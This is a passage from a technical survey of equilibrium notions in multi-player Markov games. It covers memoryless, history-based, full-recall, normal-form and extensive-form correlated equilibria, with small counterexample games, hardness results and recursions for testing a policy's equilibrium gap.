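Earlier actions and recommendations do not appear in this formula, and they do not affect what happens next either. If player $i$ takes action $a'$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_h(a_{-i}\mid s,\hat a)\,\mathbb P_h(s'\mid s,a',a_{-i})$, and the next recommendation comes from a new draw at $s'$. Player $i$'s remaining rewards therefore depend on the history only through the pair $(s,\hat a)$, so player $i$ faces a Markov decision process whose states are these pairs.

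A full-recall modification is a history-dependent policy for that decision process, and player $i$ gains nothing from the history. At the last step, the best action and its value depend only on the current state and recommendation, and the same reasoning then applies at each earlier step. Some best policy therefore assigns one action to each step, state and recommendation, which makes it a memoryless modification. The memoryless deviator thus does as well as the one with full recall, and so does the history-based deviator, whose information lies between theirs.

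The three gaps are equal, so the three notions also agree for approximate equilibria. The proof fails when one signal $\omega$ influences several steps, because an earlier recommendation may then carry information about what the other players will do later. Such policies are common in learning. According to Liu and colleagues, the sample-efficient methods that do not estimate the transition probabilities output nested mixtures of Markov policies, and these mixtures are generally not Markov.

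### When one signal governs several steps

A small game separates memoryless from history-based modifications. At step 1, player 2 chooses x or y while player 1 waits, and the next state is the same either way. At step 2, each player chooses x or y, and player 1 gets 1 for matching player 2 and 0 otherwise. Player 2's rewards are always 0. Before play, a fair coin selects x or y, and player 2 plays the selected action at both steps. Player 1's recommendation at step 2 is always x.

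Player 1 gets 1/2 on average by obeying. A memoryless deviator always receives the recommendation x in the same state, so it can only choose one fixed action, which also yields 1/2. A history-based deviator has seen player 2's first move and gets 1 by copying it. The policy is therefore an exact equilibrium under the memoryless definition but has a gap of 1/2 under the history-based one.

It also fails to be a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player who ignores the coin can still watch player 2's first move. So when modifications are memoryless and policies are non-Markov, a "correlated equilibrium" need not be a coarse correlated equilibrium. Mao and colleagues apply memoryless modifications to policies that may depend on the history, and they cite the usual nesting of the three equilibria. Read literally, their definitions make this policy a correlated equilibrium but not a coarse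 correlated equilibrium. Letting modifications depend on the history avoids the problem.

Those have their own limitation, which appears once a player disobeys. In the following game, only player 1 acts at step 1. Playing L gives player 1 a reward of 0.6 and ends the game, while playing R gives no reward and leads to state $c$. At $c$ both players choose x or y, and player 1 gets 1 for matching player 2 and 0 otherwise. Player 2's reward is again always 0.

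The policy draws a hidden signal $\omega$, which is L or R with equal probability, and recommends $\omega$ to player 1 at step 1. At $c$, player 2 plays x if $\omega$ is R and y if $\omega$ is L. Player 1's recommendation at $c$ is always x, so it reveals nothing about $\omega$.

An obedient player 1 gets 0.6 when $\omega$ is L. When $\omega$ is R, both players choose x at $c$ and player 1 gets 1. The average is 0.8. A history-based deviator has four possible rules at step 1:

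| Rule at step 1 | What arriving at $c$ reveals | Best choice at $c$ | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | $\omega$ is R | x | 0.8 |
| Always play L | Play never arrives | None | 0.6 |
| Always play R | Nothing | x or y | 0.5 |
| Play the opposite | $\omega$ is L | y | 0.8 |

No rule earns more than 0.8, so the policy is an exact correlated equilibrium in Jin and colleagues' sense. Yet player 1 can get 1 every time by always playing R first, then choosing x if the first recommendation was R and y if it was L. Player 1 must remember that recommendation, because the history shows only that player 1 played R. A history-based deviator can record the recommendation in the history only by acting differently on L and R, which gives up the payoff of 1 half the time.

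The policy has a gap of 0.2 against full-recall modifications. Full recall is the more natural assumption about a real deviating player, since a player who hears a recommendation can usually write it down. A history-based guarantee is enough only if the policy is Markov or something prevents players from recording their recommendations.

### Seeing the whole plan

A player who sees the whole plan also knows future recommendations. To define an NFCE, treat every deterministic policy as a single action in a huge one-step game and apply Aumann's condition to it. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the probability that the mediator selects the joint deterministic policy $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)$, and let $\Pi_i$ be the set of player $i$'s deterministic policies, history-dependent ones included. Then $\mu$ is an NFCE if

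$$\sum_{\pi}\mu(\pi)\,V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1)\ \ge\ \sum_{\pi}\mu(\pi)\,V_{i,1}^{(\phi_i(\pi_i),\,\pi_{-i})}(s_1)\qquad\text{for every player } i\text{ and every }\phi_i:\Pi_i\to\Pi_i .$$

Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, use the entry game to show the effect. Under the shared coin, player 1's plan is either "Enter, then B" or "Enter, then S". A player who sees "Enter, then B" expects 2 and obeys. A player who sees "Enter, then S" expects 1 and does better to stop for 5/4. The expected payoff from this deviation is

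$$\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac54=\tfrac{13}{8},$$

compared with 3/2 for obeying, so the gap is 1/8. The coin policy is Markov and an exact equilibrium against the other three kinds of modification. It survives them because player 1 hears only "Enter" at the start and learns how the coin fell after the chance to stop has passed.

Plan-based modifications rule out more than this one policy. No NFCE of the entry game can include the plan "Enter, then S" for player 1, because it yields at most 1. Player 1 therefore always plays B after entering. If player 2 were recommended S in a case where player 1 enters, switching to B would raise player 2's payoff from 0 to 1. So in every NFCE, the players choose (B,B) whenever player 1 enters. Player 2's expected payoff is then at most 1, so no NFCE achieves the equal split of 3/2 each.

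Whether this loss is real depends on how players receive their recommendations. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of a traffic coordinator that sends complete routing policies to autonomous vehicles before departure, so each vehicle can inspect its whole policy and decide whether to follow it. In Jin and colleagues' method, players receive a random seed at the start, and a player with the seed and a record of their own policies can likewise work out in advance which of those policies they will have to use. In the entry game, the coin policy is stable only if someone withholds the outcome of the coin until player 1 has entered.

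### Constant-expectation equilibria

The usual way to build an equilibrium of a Markov game is to work backwards from the last step and give each state its expected value. In the entry game, player 1's value at $b$ is then 3/2, which is correct on average but wrong if player 1 knows that S comes next. Anagnostides and colleagues fix this by choosing, in every stage game, an equilibrium in which a player's recommendation reveals nothing about that player's own payoff.

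A constant-expectation correlated equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium $\mu$ of a one-step game in which, for each player $i$, there is a number $v_i$ such that

$$\mathbb E_{\boldsymbol a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(\boldsymbol a)\mid a_i\big]=v_i\qquad\text{for every recommendation } a_i \text{ that has positive probability.}$$

Sorin introduced the idea in 1998 as "distribution equilibrium", and Anagnostides and colleagues take the current name from work by Heller in 2012. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, because all the actions a player uses with positive probability must earn the same amount against the others' independent play. Some correlated play qualifies too. Suppose two players each get 1 for matching on either of two actions and 0 for missing. If they use a shared fair coin to choose which action to match on, the result is a constant-expectation equilibrium. If matching on the second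 action pays only 1/2, the same coin still gives a correlated equilibrium, but each player's expected payoff now depends on which action the coin selects.

The shared coin at $b$ fails the test, since player 1 expects 2 after B and 1 after S. Another policy at $b$ passes it. Let the mediator choose (B,B), (B,S) or (S,S) with probability 1/3 each. If player 1 hears B, player 2 is equally likely to play either action, so B is worth 1 and S is worth 1/2. If player 1 hears S, player 2 plays S too, so S is worth 1 and B is worth 0. By symmetry, player 2 also does best to obey, and each player expects 1 after every recommendation. This is less than the coin's 3/2 but more than the 2/3 that each gets in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise. Even if player 1 knows the whole plan, they still expect 1 from entering, whatever the plan contains. They therefore always stop when Stop pays 5/4, and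 would always enter if it paid 3/4.

### Computing an NFCE

The algorithm of Anagnostides and colleagues finds an ε-approximate NFCE when the rewards and transition probabilities are known. They scale rewards so that every total lies between 0 and 1, and write $n$ for the number of players. The method works as follows:

1. Start at the last step and work towards the first. In each state, form the stage game, using values already assigned to the states of the next step.
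2. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into a grid with spacing $\eta=\varepsilon/H$, and try each way of assigning one grid value $\ell_i$ to each player.
3. For each assignment, solve a linear program that looks for a correlated equilibrium of the stage game in which every recommendation to player $i$ is worth between $\ell_i$ and $\ell_i+\eta$. At least one assignment must work, because the stage game has a Nash equilibrium.
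4. Keep the distribution found and assign the values $\ell_i$ to the state.
5. Before play, draw a joint action for every step and state, all independently of one another, and give each player their complete plan.

The proof relies on the independent draws in step 5 as much as on the constant expectations. Because the draws are independent, a player's recommendations in other states reveal nothing about what the other players will do in the current one. Given their plan, a player therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Obeying is worth at least $\ell_i$ in each state, and a deviation can add at most $\eta$ at each remaining step, so it gains at most $H\eta=\varepsilon$ over the whole game. This bound holds for every plan a player might receive, which is stronger than a bound on the average over plans.

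The running time is

$$S\left(\frac{AH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(n)}\mathrm{poly}(L),$$

where $S$ counts the states over all steps, $A$ is the largest number of actions any player has in a state, and $L$ is the number of bits needed to write the game down. For a fixed number of players the time is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\varepsilon$. The best earlier methods that cover games of this kind took time exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

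The number of linear programs per state and the number of unknowns in each grow exponentially with the number of players. With $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the grid has 101 values. Two players with ten actions each need at most 10,201 programs per state, each with 100 unknown probabilities. Ten such players need up to about $10^{20}$ programs per state, each with ten billion unknowns.

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that such limits are hard to remove if recommendations are independent across states, as they are in step 5. Recommendations to different players in the same state may still be correlated. Under this condition, finding an ε-approximate NFCE is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient algorithm is known. It is hard even when the game has only two steps, in either of two cases:

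- The game has $n+1$ players with two actions each in every state, a compact description replaces the full payoff tables, and $\varepsilon=1/(3072n)$.
- The game has three players and a constant number of states, and ε is exponentially small.

The two cases correspond to the algorithm's two weaknesses. Its running time is exponential in the number of players, and it is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ rather than in the number of digits of $\varepsilon$.

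The proof turns a one-step game $G$ with $n$ players into a Markov game with one additional player, the tester. Chance first picks one of the $n$ players, who plays matching pennies against the tester. If their coins match, the chosen player gets 2, and otherwise the tester gets 2. If the chosen player showed heads, the original $n$ players then play $G$, and otherwise play ends.

In equilibrium the tester mixes heads and tails so that the chosen player is indifferent between tails and heads followed by an average payoff from $G$. Advance news about $G$ upsets this balance. Suppose a player's recommendations in $G$ are worth 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The tester shows heads with probability 3/8, so heads is worth 0.75 plus the payoff from $G$, and tails is worth 1.25. A player who holds the plan shows heads before a good recommendation, for 1.55, and tails before a bad one, for 1.25.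 This player averages 1.4, while a player without the news averages 1.25. To remove such gains, the recommendations in $G$ must form an approximate constant-expectation equilibrium. An efficient method for finding NFCEs of this kind would therefore also find constant-expectation equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that problem PPAD-hard for many-player games with two actions per player at constant precision, and for two-player games at exponentially small precision.

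These hardness results do not cover plans whose recommendations are correlated across states. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether such plans would allow an efficient algorithm for many players.

### Recommendations that stop after a deviation

In all four kinds of modification, a player who disobeys keeps access to later recommendations. *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) defines an equilibrium notion for games written as trees of moves, under which a player who disobeys loses this access. Each player has information sets, which are groups of positions the player cannot tell apart. Before the game starts, a device generates a move for every information set, and a player hears the recommended move only on reaching that set. In a Markov game written as a tree, a player's information set is the history so far.

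In the usual definition of extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), which *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) follows, a player who disobeys a recommendation receives no more of them, while the other players continue to receive theirs. The deviator obeys until it receives a particular recommendation at some information set, then chooses its own actions from there on. In *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) describe another reading of the original definition, in which the deviator still receives every later recommendation. They explain that the version without later recommendations became the convention because it keeps the number of things a deviator might remember small, which makes equilibria efficient to compute.

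The same name has a different meaning in Solan (2000), *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*. Solan's device sends each player a private signal at every stage, and the signals may depend on earlier signals but not on play. The device therefore cannot stop sending signals when a player disobeys. Solan showed that allowing communication, among the players or with the device, adds no equilibrium payoffs. Solan (2001), *Characterization of correlated equilibria in stochastic games*, considers more general devices, which receive messages from the players and react to past play.

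Whether silence makes an equilibrium easier or harder to sustain depends on the policy. Take the game with L, R and state $c$ again, but let the mediator always recommend L. If player 1 nevertheless plays R, the mediator tosses a coin at $c$ and recommends x to both players or y to both. A deviator who still hears recommendations plays R, obeys at $c$ and gets 1 instead of 0.6. A deviator who hears nothing at $c$ matches player 2 only half the time, for 0.5, and so prefers L. The gaps of this policy and of the three earlier ones are:

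| Policy | Memoryless | History-based | Full-recall | Plan-based (NFCE) | EFCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 repeats a coin's choice | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 hears the hidden signal $\omega$ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Entry game with the shared coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Mediator always recommends L | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows show that neither EFCE nor the history-based notion contains the other, and the same holds for EFCE and the memoryless notion. With the hidden signal, an EFCE deviator can disobey on hearing L, remember that recommendation and play y at $c$, so the policy is not an EFCE, although it passes the history-based test. When the mediator always recommends L, the policy is an EFCE but fails the history-based test. This last policy is Markov, so EFCE differs from the other notions even among Markov policies.

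For every policy, the EFCE gap is at most the full-recall gap, because a full-recall deviator knows everything that an EFCE deviator knows and can ignore the recommendations that come after its first disobedience. Every equilibrium against full-recall modifications is therefore an EFCE, and so is every NFCE.

Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, define a series of notions between EFCE and full recall. In a $K$-EFCE, a player keeps receiving recommendations until they have disobeyed $K$ times, and then plays without them. With $K=0$ this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, with $K=1$ it is an EFCE, and with no limit on $K$ it is the full-recall notion. They prove that the gap never falls as $K$ rises. They also prove that each increase in $K$ gives a strictly stronger notion, since for each $K$ some game with $K+1$ steps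 has a policy whose gap is 0 for $K$ disobediences and at least 1/3 for $K+1$.

At $K=1$, Song, Mei and Bai's definition gives the same exact equilibria as the usual EFCE definition, but a different gap for approximate ones. The usual gap counts only deviations triggered by a single recommendation, while their deviator can respond to several that lie on different branches of the tree. Their gap is at least as large as the usual one and can exceed it by a factor of up to the number of a player's information sets times the number of actions.

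Computing an equilibrium that withstands better-informed deviators also takes longer. For $K$ up to $H$, the number of iterations that Song, Mei and Bai's algorithm needs grows as $X A^{K}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring factors that depend on the horizon. Here $X$ is the largest number of information sets and $A$ the largest number of actions of any player. Each additional disobedience multiplies the bound by about $A$. In a Markov game written as a tree, $X$ is the number of histories, which grows exponentially with the number of steps.

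## Testing whether a policy is an equilibrium

Testing whether a policy is an equilibrium means comparing it with each player's best deviation, and there are too many deviations to try one by one. In a game with 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions per player, a memoryless strategy modification assigns a replacement action to each of 10 recommendations at each of 1,000 pairs of step and state, so a single player has $10^{10{,}000}$ modifications. If the game is known and the policy is Markov, the best deviation can be computed directly by working backwards from the last step.

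### Three recursions

The test needs three numbers for each player $i$, step $h$ and state $s$: the value $V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)$ of following the policy, the value $V^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s)$ of a best response, and the value $V^{\mathrm{mod}}_{i,h}(s)$ of the best strategy modification. All three are zero after the last step. At earlier steps, each one has its own stage payoffs, built from its own values one step later:

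$$Q^{\bullet}_{i,h}(s,\boldsymbol a)=r_{i,h}(s,\boldsymbol a)+\sum_{s'}\mathbb P_h(s'\mid s,\boldsymbol a)\,V^{\bullet}_{i,h+1}(s'),$$

where $\bullet$ stands for $\pi$, $\dagger$ or mod. The recursions differ in how they turn these payoffs into the value of a state:

$$V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)=\sum_{a_i}\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_h(a_i,a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

$$V^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s)=\max_{b}\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i,h}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s,b,a_{-i}),$$

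$$V^{\mathrm{mod}}_{i,h}(s)=\sum_{a_i}\max_{b}\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_h(a_i,a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q^{\mathrm{mod}}_{i,h}(s,b,a_{-i}).$$

The first is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Liu and colleagues use the other two in their proofs for multi-player games.

In the second recursion, player $i$ receives no recommendation and picks one action $b$ against the others' marginal policy. Averaging over the others' actions gives an ordinary Markov decision process, with reward $\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i,h}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_{i,h}(s,b,a_{-i})$ and transition probabilities averaged in the same way. The recursion is the standard method for solving such a process.

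In the third recursion, player $i$ hears the recommendation $a_i$ before choosing an action, so there is a separate maximum for each recommendation. The weights $\pi_h(a_i,a_{-i}\mid s)$ are joint probabilities, so each maximum is already weighted by the probability of hearing that recommendation. The recursion therefore needs no conditional probabilities, and recommendations that never occur contribute zero.

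At the initial state, the coarse gap is the largest value of $V^{\dagger}-V^{\pi}$ over the players, and the correlated gap is the largest value of $V^{\mathrm{mod}}-V^{\pi}$. The policy is a coarse correlated or correlated equilibrium if the corresponding gap is zero. It is a Nash equilibrium if the coarse gap is zero and, in each state, the joint table is the product of the players' marginal probabilities. With two players and two actions each, the table is a product exactly when its determinant is zero. The shared coin in the entry game puts 1/2 in two opposite corners and 0 in the others, so its determinant is 1/4 and it is not a Nash equilibrium.

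An every-state test uses the same subtractions at every step and state, which takes almost no extra work because the recursions have already computed all the numbers.

With more than two players, the marginal policy $\pi_{-i}$ must keep the correlation among the other players. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves that, with two players, a best response to a correlated policy earns the same as it would if the opponent drew independently from the same probabilities. To see why this fails with three, suppose players 2 and 3 each show heads or tails, and player 1 gets 1 for correctly guessing whether their coins agree and 0 otherwise. If players 2 and 3 share one fair coin, player 1 can always win by guessing "agree", so the best-response value is 1. A tester who multiplied their separate probabilities would report 1/2.

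### What the test costs

Let $|\mathcal A|$ be the number of joint actions, $A_i$ the number of actions of player $i$, and $S$ the number of states. In each recursion, forming the stage payoffs takes one multiplication per entry of the transition table, or $HS^2|\mathcal A|$ in all. Turning payoffs into values adds about $HS|\mathcal A|$ operations in the first two recursions and $HSA_i|\mathcal A|$ in the third, where player $i$ compares $A_i$ replacements after each of $A_i$ recommendations. With two players and the numbers above, forming the payoffs takes ten million multiplications. The maximisation adds a hundred thousand operations for the best response and a million for the best modification, so testing for the stricter notion takes about a tenth more operations.

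The test therefore requires roughly one pass over the game's description for each player and each recursion. This description grows exponentially with the number of players unless the game has a compact form.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-hard even when the game has one step, but checking a proposed one takes only a few sums and maxima. This difference is useful in proofs. For example, one proof step in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) enumerates candidate pairs of strategies, checks the Nash gap of each in polynomial time and outputs one that passes.

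The third recursion averages over recommendations, so an approximate correlated equilibrium can still allow a large gain after a rare recommendation. If a player hears some recommendation once in a hundred plays and could then gain 1 by disobeying, this adds only 0.01 to the average gain. For one-step games, Anagnostides and colleagues therefore distinguish a conditional version, in which the gain must be at most δ after every recommendation that has positive probability. The two versions agree at δ = 0 because, as Aumann argued, a gain after any one recommendation is also a gain overall.

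### One game in two orders

The following game shows the difference between several tests that are easy to confuse. It has a matching step and a bonus step. In the matching step, each player chooses 0 or 1, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. In the bonus step, only player 1 acts, choosing X for a payoff of 0 or Y for a payoff of 0.4, and player 2 gets 0 either way. Neither step affects the other, so they can come in either order.

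The policy to test has the players match by following a shared fair coin, and has player 1 choose X. For player 1, the three recursions give:

| Order | Step and state | Follow the policy | Best response | Best modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching first** | Step 2, bonus | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| | Step 1, matching | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| **Bonus first** | Step 2, matching | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| | Step 1, bonus | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

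In the matching step, player 2 plays each action with marginal probability 1/2, so player 1 gets 1/2 from either action if it ignores the coin. A modifier can choose the best action separately for each recommendation. Player 1 hears 0 with probability 1/2 and is then sure to match by playing 0, which contributes 1/2. Hearing 1 contributes another 1/2 in the same way, so the total is 1, the same as for obeying.

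From the start, player 1 gets 1 by following the policy and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 by deviating independently, in either order. Player 2 gets 1 by following the policy and 1/2 by ignoring the coin. The policy is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium from the start in both orders. It is not a correlated equilibrium in either order, because player 1 can get 1.4 by obeying the coin and replacing X with Y.

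Player 1 does not gain by taking the bonus, because a coarse deviator gives up the coin for the whole game. The deviator loses 0.5 in the matching step and gains only 0.4 from Y. If Y gave more than 0.5, the policy would fail in both orders.

The result of the every-state test depends on the order of the steps. With matching first, player 1 has already collected the coin's benefit on reaching the bonus state, so it has nothing left to lose by deviating. The policy fails there because X earns 0 and Y earns 0.4. Play reaches this state in every episode, so the failure does not come from rare or unreachable states. With the bonus first, the policy passes at both steps, since 0.9 and 0.5 are both less than 1. In the terminology of *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023), the policy is a perfect coarse correlated equilibrium if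 the bonus comes first and only a non-perfect one if matching comes first.

Like Liu and colleagues, Ni, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games*, test exact equilibria at every state but ε-approximate equilibria only at the start. With matching first, the policy is an ε-approximate equilibrium by their definition for every ε > 0, but it isn't an exact equilibrium.

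### The stage-game test

A shortcut skips the second and third recursions. It computes only the policy's own values, forms the stage game with payoffs $Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,\cdot)$ at each step and state, and tests whether the distribution $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ is an equilibrium of that one-step game. For two players with $n$ and $m$ actions, the coarse condition for a one-step game consists of $n+m$ linear inequalities, as Liu and colleagues note. The shortcut is sound in one direction, in that a policy with small gaps in all its stage games has a small gap overall.

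Suppose that no player can gain more than $\delta\ge 0$ in any stage game by modifying recommendations. Then for every player, step and state,

$$V^{\mathrm{mod}}_{i,h}(s)\le V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)+(H-h+1)\,\delta .$$

The proof runs backwards.

1. After the last step both values are zero, so the bound holds with no steps left.
2. Suppose that it holds at step $h+1$, so that in every state the best modification is worth at most $(H-h)\delta$ more than obeying. An average over next states cannot exceed this either, so $Q^{\mathrm{mod}}_{i,h}(s,\boldsymbol a)\le Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,\boldsymbol a)+(H-h)\delta$ for every joint action.
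3. Put this into the third recursion. The probabilities sum to one, so the constant comes out of the maxima:

$$V^{\mathrm{mod}}_{i,h}(s)\le\sum_{a_i}\max_b\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_h(a_i,a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,b,a_{-i})+(H-h)\delta .$$

4. The double sum with the maxima is what player $i$ gets from the best modification in the stage game, which by assumption is at most $V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)+\delta$. Adding the two terms gives $(H-h+1)\delta$.

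At $h=1$ the total is $H\delta$. The same proof works for best responses, with a single maximum, so it covers coarse correlated equilibrium and, for product policies, Nash equilibrium.

No multiple of δ smaller than $H\delta$ bounds the total gap in every game. If a player can take 0 or δ at each of $H$ steps and the policy always takes 0, every stage gap is δ and the total gap is exactly $H\delta$. A tighter bound is possible when the gaps differ across steps. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) bounds the Nash gap by the sum of the largest one-step gains at each step, so a large gain at one step is counted once rather than $H$ times. The same induction gives this bound for modifications. In the bonus-first game, the stage gains from modifying are 0.4 at step 1 and 0 at step 2, so the tighter bound is 0.4, which equals the true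 gap, while $H\delta$ is 0.8.

Whether the converse holds depends on the equilibrium notion. A Markov policy that passes the correlated equilibrium test at every state also passes every stage-game test, because a player who could gain δ in some stage game could modify the recommendation there, obey from then on, and gain δ from that state. The same reasoning works for Nash equilibrium, where a player can deviate once and then return to their own policy. For these two notions, the exact every-state test and the exact stage-game test therefore accept the same Markov policies.

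For coarse correlated equilibrium, the stage test and the definition can disagree. With the bonus first, player 1 gets 0 + 1 from X and 0.4 + 1 from Y in the stage game at step 1, because following the policy afterwards is worth 1 in both cases. X is dominated, so the stage test rejects the policy, although the definition accepts it at every state. They disagree because the stage game assigns the full continuation value of 1 to a player who has opted out, whereas under the definition that player can no longer use the coin and expects only 1/2 from the matching step.

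The stage test with the coarse condition is stricter than coarse correlated equilibrium. It guards against players who decide at each step, before hearing the recommendation, whether to follow it or choose their own action, and who may return to the recommendations later. If every stage gap is at most zero, no such player gains anywhere, by the same induction as before. If some stage gap is positive, a player gains by opting out at that state alone. The test is a reasonable standard for a mediator who lets players leave and rejoin, but a policy that fails it may still be a coarse correlated equilibrium.

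In two-player zero-sum games the mistake is harmless at ε = 0. A best response earns a player at least their value of the game in every state, whatever the opponent does. Under an every-state coarse equilibrium, each player therefore gets at least their value, and since the two values sum to zero, each gets exactly that. Following the policy and best-responding to it are then worth the same everywhere, so $Q^{\dagger}=Q^{\pi}$ and the second recursion is the stage test. This argument doesn't apply to the matching-and-bonus game, because both players want to match. Park and colleagues show that coarse equilibria also reduce to Nash equilibria in a larger class, which includes multi-player zero-sum games where each player's stage payoff is a sum of two-player interactions. In these games, multiplying the players' separate probabilities state by state turns any Markov coarse correlated equilibrium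 into a Markov Nash equilibrium.

A cruder version of the shortcut tests each state using only the immediate rewards. It can reject an equilibrium or accept a policy that is not one. In the entry game with the shared coin, player 1's immediate reward is 0 for Enter and 5/4 for Stop, so this test would show a gain of 5/4 from stopping, even though entering is worth 3/2 once later rewards are included.

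### Policies that are not Markov

The three recursions above assume a Markov policy, but they also work for some non-Markov policies if histories replace states. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) defines general policies as maps from the history to a probability distribution over actions. Under such a policy, the players randomise afresh at each step, so the history contains everything that a deviator could use.

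In other policies, a hidden signal ω persists from step to step. In *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, Mu, Chen and Jia (2026) define correlated policies this way and note that a best response to one need not be Markov.

Replacing such a policy with its average behaviour in each state can hide a large gap. In the game where player 2 repeats an action chosen by a coin flip, applying the recursions to the averages gives a gap of zero, although player 1 gains 1/2 by copying player 2's first move.

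A correct test has to track what the deviator can infer. Take finitely many values of ω, and let $a^{\omega}_{-i}$ be the actions that the others' policies prescribe after history $\tau$ when the signal is ω. Let $\beta_\tau(\omega)$ be the probability that player $i$ assigns to ω after seeing $\tau$. To find it, start from the original probabilities, discard every ω under which the others would have acted differently, and rescale the rest to sum to one. Transitions reveal nothing further, since they depend only on states and actions. The best-response value then satisfies

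$$V^{\dagger}_{i,h}(\tau)=\max_b\sum_{\omega}\beta_\tau(\omega)\Big[r_{i,h}(s_h,b,a^{\omega}_{-i})+\sum_{s'}\mathbb P_h(s'\mid s_h,b,a^{\omega}_{-i})\,V^{\dagger}_{i,h+1}\big(\tau,(b,a^{\omega}_{-i}),s'\big)\Big].$$

In the repeated-coin game, $\beta$ is 1/2 for each side at the start. After player 2's first move, $\beta$ is 1 for the side that fell, so the maximum at step 2 is 1.

For modifications, the same recursion works if player $i$ remembers every recommendation, with $\beta$ also conditioned on what player $i$ has heard. It fails for history-based modifications, which Jin and colleagues use. In the earlier game with L, R and the state $c$, the best action at $c$ depends on the rule that player 1 followed at step 1, so one cannot solve the last step first. One has to compare whole rules or settle for the full-recall gap, which is an upper bound on the history-based gap.

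Mu and colleagues, like Mao and colleagues, pair non-Markov policies with memoryless modifications, so anyone using their definitions should test for both correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium.

Exponential running time seems hard to avoid in general. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that finding a best response to a non-Markov policy is computationally hard if learning parities with noise is hard, as researchers widely believe. In that problem, a learner sees bit strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd or even, and must predict well even though some labels are wrong. The hardness result holds even for a game with only two states per step.

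### Bounding the gap from above

Learning algorithms often output exactly such policies, so their designers prove that the gap is small without computing a best response. Jin and colleagues do this by giving the deviator extra information. Their output policy chooses, in each state, one of the $t$ earlier training visits to that state at that step. It picks visit $j$ with a weight $\alpha_t^j$, copies the policies from the episode $k_j$ in which that visit took place, and continues in the same way from episode $k_j$. The index $j$ is part of the shared signal, and a deviator does not see it. Suppose that the deviator learns $j$ after each step, before choosing how to continue. This can only help, because a maximum taken separately for each $j$ is at least as large as a single maximum for all of them together. Hence

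$$V^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s)\le\max_b\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_t^j\,\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi^{k_j}_{-i,h}(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,b,a_{-i})+\sum_{s'}\mathbb P_h(s'\mid s,b,a_{-i})\,V^{\dagger,k_j}_{i,h+1}(s')\Big],$$

where $V^{\dagger,k_j}_{i,h+1}$ is the best-response value against the continuation from episode $k_j$. Replacing those values with their own upper bounds gives a recursion with one number per step, state and training episode, instead of one per history.

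*Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* proves a similar result for strategy modifications, again for an algorithm that outputs a recursive mixture of past policies. The mixture is an approximate correlated equilibrium if each player has low weighted swap regret in every state, meaning that no fixed rule for replacing one action with another would have earned the player much more over the training rounds. For non-Markov policies, this condition serves the same purpose as the stage-game test, but it uses an average over training rounds instead of a single stage game.

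Such bounds can certify an equilibrium but cannot refute one. In the game with L, R and $c$, following the policy is worth 0.8 to player 1, and the most player 1 can get while ignoring the signal is 0.6, by playing L, so the policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium. However, if player 1 learned ω on reaching $c$, playing R and then matching would yield 1. This upper bound exceeds the value of the policy by 0.2, and the test is inconclusive. Refuting an equilibrium requires a specific deviation that earns more than the policy, and simulated play is enough to estimate what any given deviation earns.

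## Why the three sets are nested

Every Nash equilibrium of a Markov game is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium:

$$\text{Nash}\ \subseteq\ \text{CE}\ \subseteq\ \text{CCE}.$$

Nash equilibrium is the most demanding of the three notions, so the fewest policies satisfy it and its set is the smallest. Coarse correlated equilibrium is the loosest and has the largest set, with correlated equilibrium in between.

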